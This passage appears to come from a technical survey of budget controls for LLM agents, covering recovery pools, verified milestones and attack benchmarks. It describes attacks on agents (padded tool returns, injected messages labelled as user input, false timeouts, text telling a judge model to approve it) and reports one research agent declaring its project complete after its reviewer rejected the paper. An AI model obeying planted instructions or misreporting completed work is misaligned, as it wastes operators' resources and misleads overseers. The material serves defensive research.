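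Agent libOS also charges each process's resource use to all the processes above it, so an agent cannot gain resources by starting sub-agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) likewise requires the budgets that an agent delegates to fit within its own, and combines these limits with deadlines and success criteria in one contract.

### Recovery without a new budget

If the host ends the task whenever a subtask runs out of tokens, an attacker can easily stop the work. But if the host granted more resources after each failure, the attacker could get more by causing failures. Bounded Autonomy sets aside a fixed share of the cap for recovery. All subtasks draw on this pool, and neither retries nor successful recoveries refill it. The run also has a maximum number of attempts.

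Recovery can begin when a subtask uses up its grant, when the host detects repeated calls without progress, or when a temporary failure such as a timeout occurs. The host first stops ordinary use of the budget and checks whether the last action took effect, so that the agent does not, for example, issue the same refund twice. It then builds a fresh context from verified facts and leaves out the content it has isolated.

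Suppose the cap is 300,000 tokens and the recovery pool is 20% of it, or 60,000. The agent has three subtasks, and a malicious tool returns a very long text during the second.

| Event | Used | Subtask account | Ordinary pool | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Subtask 1 receives 70,000 | 0 | 70,000 | 170,000 | 60,000 |
| Host verifies it after 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 60,000 |
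| Subtask 2 receives 80,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Host stops it after 65,000 | 105,000 | 15,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Recovery succeeds with 25,000 | 130,000 | 0 | 135,000 | 35,000 |
| Subtask 3 receives 70,000 | 130,000 | 70,000 | 65,000 | 35,000 |
| Host verifies it after 35,000 | 165,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 35,000 |

The host stops the second subtask because the next call would have to reserve 30,000 tokens (14,000 for input and up to 16,000 for output), but the account holds only 15,000. Every row adds up to 300,000.

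If the tool also ruins the recovery attempts, the second subtask can use at most its own 80,000 tokens plus the 60,000 in the pool. The run then ends after at most 180,000 tokens. The user gets no refund, but the attacker cannot reach the third subtask's tokens, because the host grants those only after verifying the second subtask.

### What the host has to trust

The guarantee holds only if all model and tool calls pass through a gateway that the operator controls and the agent has no credentials to bypass it. The provider must also count input tokens correctly and enforce the output cap. If the provider reports more tokens than the host reserved, the host ends the run, but the total may already have exceeded the cap. Hidden reasoning beyond the caller's cap would also break the guarantee, which is why Khan excludes reasoning models.

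The attacker may control documents, tool returns, error messages and database records that the agent reads, but the database the host uses to check progress must be reliable. If the same outside tool both carries out an action and confirms it, the operator has no independent check.

The ledger counts tokens, so it limits spending only loosely. On Opus 5.5 without caching, 300,000 tokens cost $1.20 if they are all input and $6 if they are all output. Tool-call fees are extra. A host could keep the same ledger in dollars by reserving the most each call could cost.

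### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 τ²-bench tasks in areas including airline, retail, telecom and banking. The baseline agent had the same task graph but no verification, grants or recovery. The recovery pool was 10% of the cap, and a run could make at most three recovery attempts. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-Flash at each attack's highest strength.

| Attack | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, defended | Reduction | Success, baseline | Success, defended |
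|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool return with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | – | 3 points lower |
| Four added messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

Both agents used about 180,000 tokens without an attack. The defence removed about 96% of the tokens that the long tool return added to this baseline, 65% of those from the added messages and 30% of those from the timeouts.

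A plain size limit on tool returns might account for much of the impressive result for the long tool return. The defended agent had such a limit as well as the grants and checks, and recovery was the only part the researchers removed on its own, so their experiment cannot show how much the verified progress contributed.

In the second attack, which Chen and colleagues call persistent context amplification, the messages reached the model labelled as coming from the user. This gives the attacker more influence than controlling a tool's output would, since models give more weight to what users write. The four messages had the same total size as the single tool return, but they added only 95,000 tokens to the baseline, while the tool return added 733,000. Probably either the messages did not stay in the context for long or many runs ended early. The defended agent solved about 18 fewer tasks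 than the baseline, so some of its saving may also come from runs that stopped before finishing.

The test software produced the timeouts by intercepting tool calls before they reached the tool. Each error message was only 256 bytes long, and the errors stopped after the fourth, so the baseline had little opportunity to waste resources. The small saving is therefore weak evidence of how much would be saved if a tool never stopped failing.

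Token use results were similar with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The defence reduced usage from about 720,000 to 186,000 tokens with the largest tool return and from 180,000 to 165,000 with four timeouts. However, at the highest strength of each of the three attacks, the defended agent solved fewer tasks than the baseline.

The defence had little effect on ordinary work. When there was no attack, the defended and undefended Qwen agents both solved 76% of the tasks, and the defended one used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek, the defended agent solved 86% of the tasks and the undefended one 83%, a difference of about four tasks, and the defended agent used 1.4% fewer tokens. The effect on token use varied more between domains. With Qwen, the defence raised token use by 9.1% on telecom tasks and lowered it by 20% on banking tasks.

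Removing recovery had a much larger effect. The table gives Qwen's averages over all attack strengths.

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without | Subtasks recovered | Share of pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added messages | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| Long tool return | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

Without recovery, the grants and stopping rules would protect the operator's tokens mostly by making tasks fail. The pool was far from empty on average, so a larger one would probably not have saved many more tasks.

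### Checks that accept bad work

If a check wrongly accepts a subtask, the host spends budget on the next one, which builds on a bad result. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that damages finished work in known ways and counts how often a check still accepts it. In the paper's own catalogue of agent tasks, the software found 47 faulty checks in code that had already passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations but looked only for the series of court reports in its own reference list, so it never examined invented cases from any other series.

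Some checks pass when there is nothing to examine. For example, if an agent deletes a file, a check for errors in that file finds none. Other checks rely on a value that the agent supplied, as when a host counts milestones in a progress file written by the agent. A stricter rule for releasing money does not correct this fault.

The repaired checks rejected all 209 damaged samples, but they accepted 23.3% of samples when Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced new kinds of damage. If an agent can submit three different bad results, and each has an independent 23.3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.767³, or 55%. The host should therefore limit attempts at each milestone.

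Later checks can also reveal that an earlier subtask was wrong. If the host lets them reopen it, the allowance for such repairs has to cover the whole run, because two subtasks with separate allowances could keep reopening each other. With R repairs for the run and mᵥ attempts for subtask v, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a maximum of

(R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

attempts. Three subtasks with four attempts each and two repairs can take at most 36.

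### Research and writing

A host can confirm a refund by checking the company's database, but it has no similar record to show whether an agent has understood four suppliers' warranty terms. The host could count each supplier as a milestone, then check that the agent fetched a page from the right website and that every sentence it quotes appears there. This would catch invented quotations but not a wrong comparison. The list of suppliers would also have to come from the user's request. If every new page counted as progress, a website could release more of the agent's budget by generating more pages.

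*Epi* (2026) describes an agent that works on research problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For a packing problem, it must submit the position and orientation of every object so that a program can confirm that they fit. A result counts only if it is valid and beats the reference by a minimum amount δ. A host could use the same rule to release money, provided that it measures each gain from the best result so far. If the total possible improvement is D, there can be at most D/δ releases, so the agent cannot keep earning money through endless tiny gains.

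An answer can pass a check and still be wrong. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), agents wrote programs that had to reproduce a set of examples, with a budget of 16 attempts per task. Stopping at the first program that reproduced the examples saved 73% of the budget but solved about ten fewer tasks than using all the attempts. Waiting for two such programs with different predictions saved up to 49% and solved almost as many tasks as the full budget. A host that considers a milestone complete at the first success may therefore allocate more of the budget to work on a wrong result.

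For more open-ended tasks, several 2026 proposals check whether further work is still changing anything. *Phronix* (2026) measures how far an attempt gets through an ordered plan, even while the task is still failing, and withdraws effort when nothing changes. It does not use the model's confidence to decide whether to do more research. *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) describes a biomedical search that stops when new abstracts barely change its conclusion. An attacker could prolong such a search with contradictory documents, so it also needs its fixed maximum number of rounds.

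*PRIME* (2026) records evidence in a ledger, uses a gate to determine which conclusions the evidence supports, and sets a budget for the checks. This makes claims easier to trace to their evidence, but someone still has to decide what evidence is sufficient. For example, a rule for a literature review can require two independent sources for a claim, but an attacker may control both.

A stopping rule based on the evidence can save far more than one that only adjusts the budget. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) compared stopping rules for an agent that searched for strategies and tested them on new data. One rule raised the standard of evidence as the number of trials grew and stopped the search when the best strategy fell below it. The search ended after 8 or 9 trials instead of 103 and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and the ranges of likely outcomes overlapped. An adaptive budget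 used the full number of trials. The result comes from one model, GPT-4.1, and from searches in which no strategy met the standard.

A host that controls only the upper limit on an agent's spending cannot prevent the agent from stopping too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that used less than half of their budgets for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

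When an agent's task is to write a text, a program can check its length, its required sections and whether its quotations match their sources, but a useless text can pass all of these checks. A second model can judge the quality, but the text may contain instructions to approve it. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit this danger by running a fixed check first and allowing the model judge only to reject work that has passed it. An attacker who persuades the judge then gains no more than the fixed check alone would have allowed. The judge can still reject good work, and its calls have to come out of the same budget.

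Where no program can judge the work, a person can approve further spending. If the operator pays a reviewer $60 an hour and each decision takes a minute, each decision costs $1. That is too much for approving another six cents of spending, but reasonable for approving another $20. For small jobs, the operator can instead set a fixed allowance for each section of the text and accept that some sections will remain unfinished.
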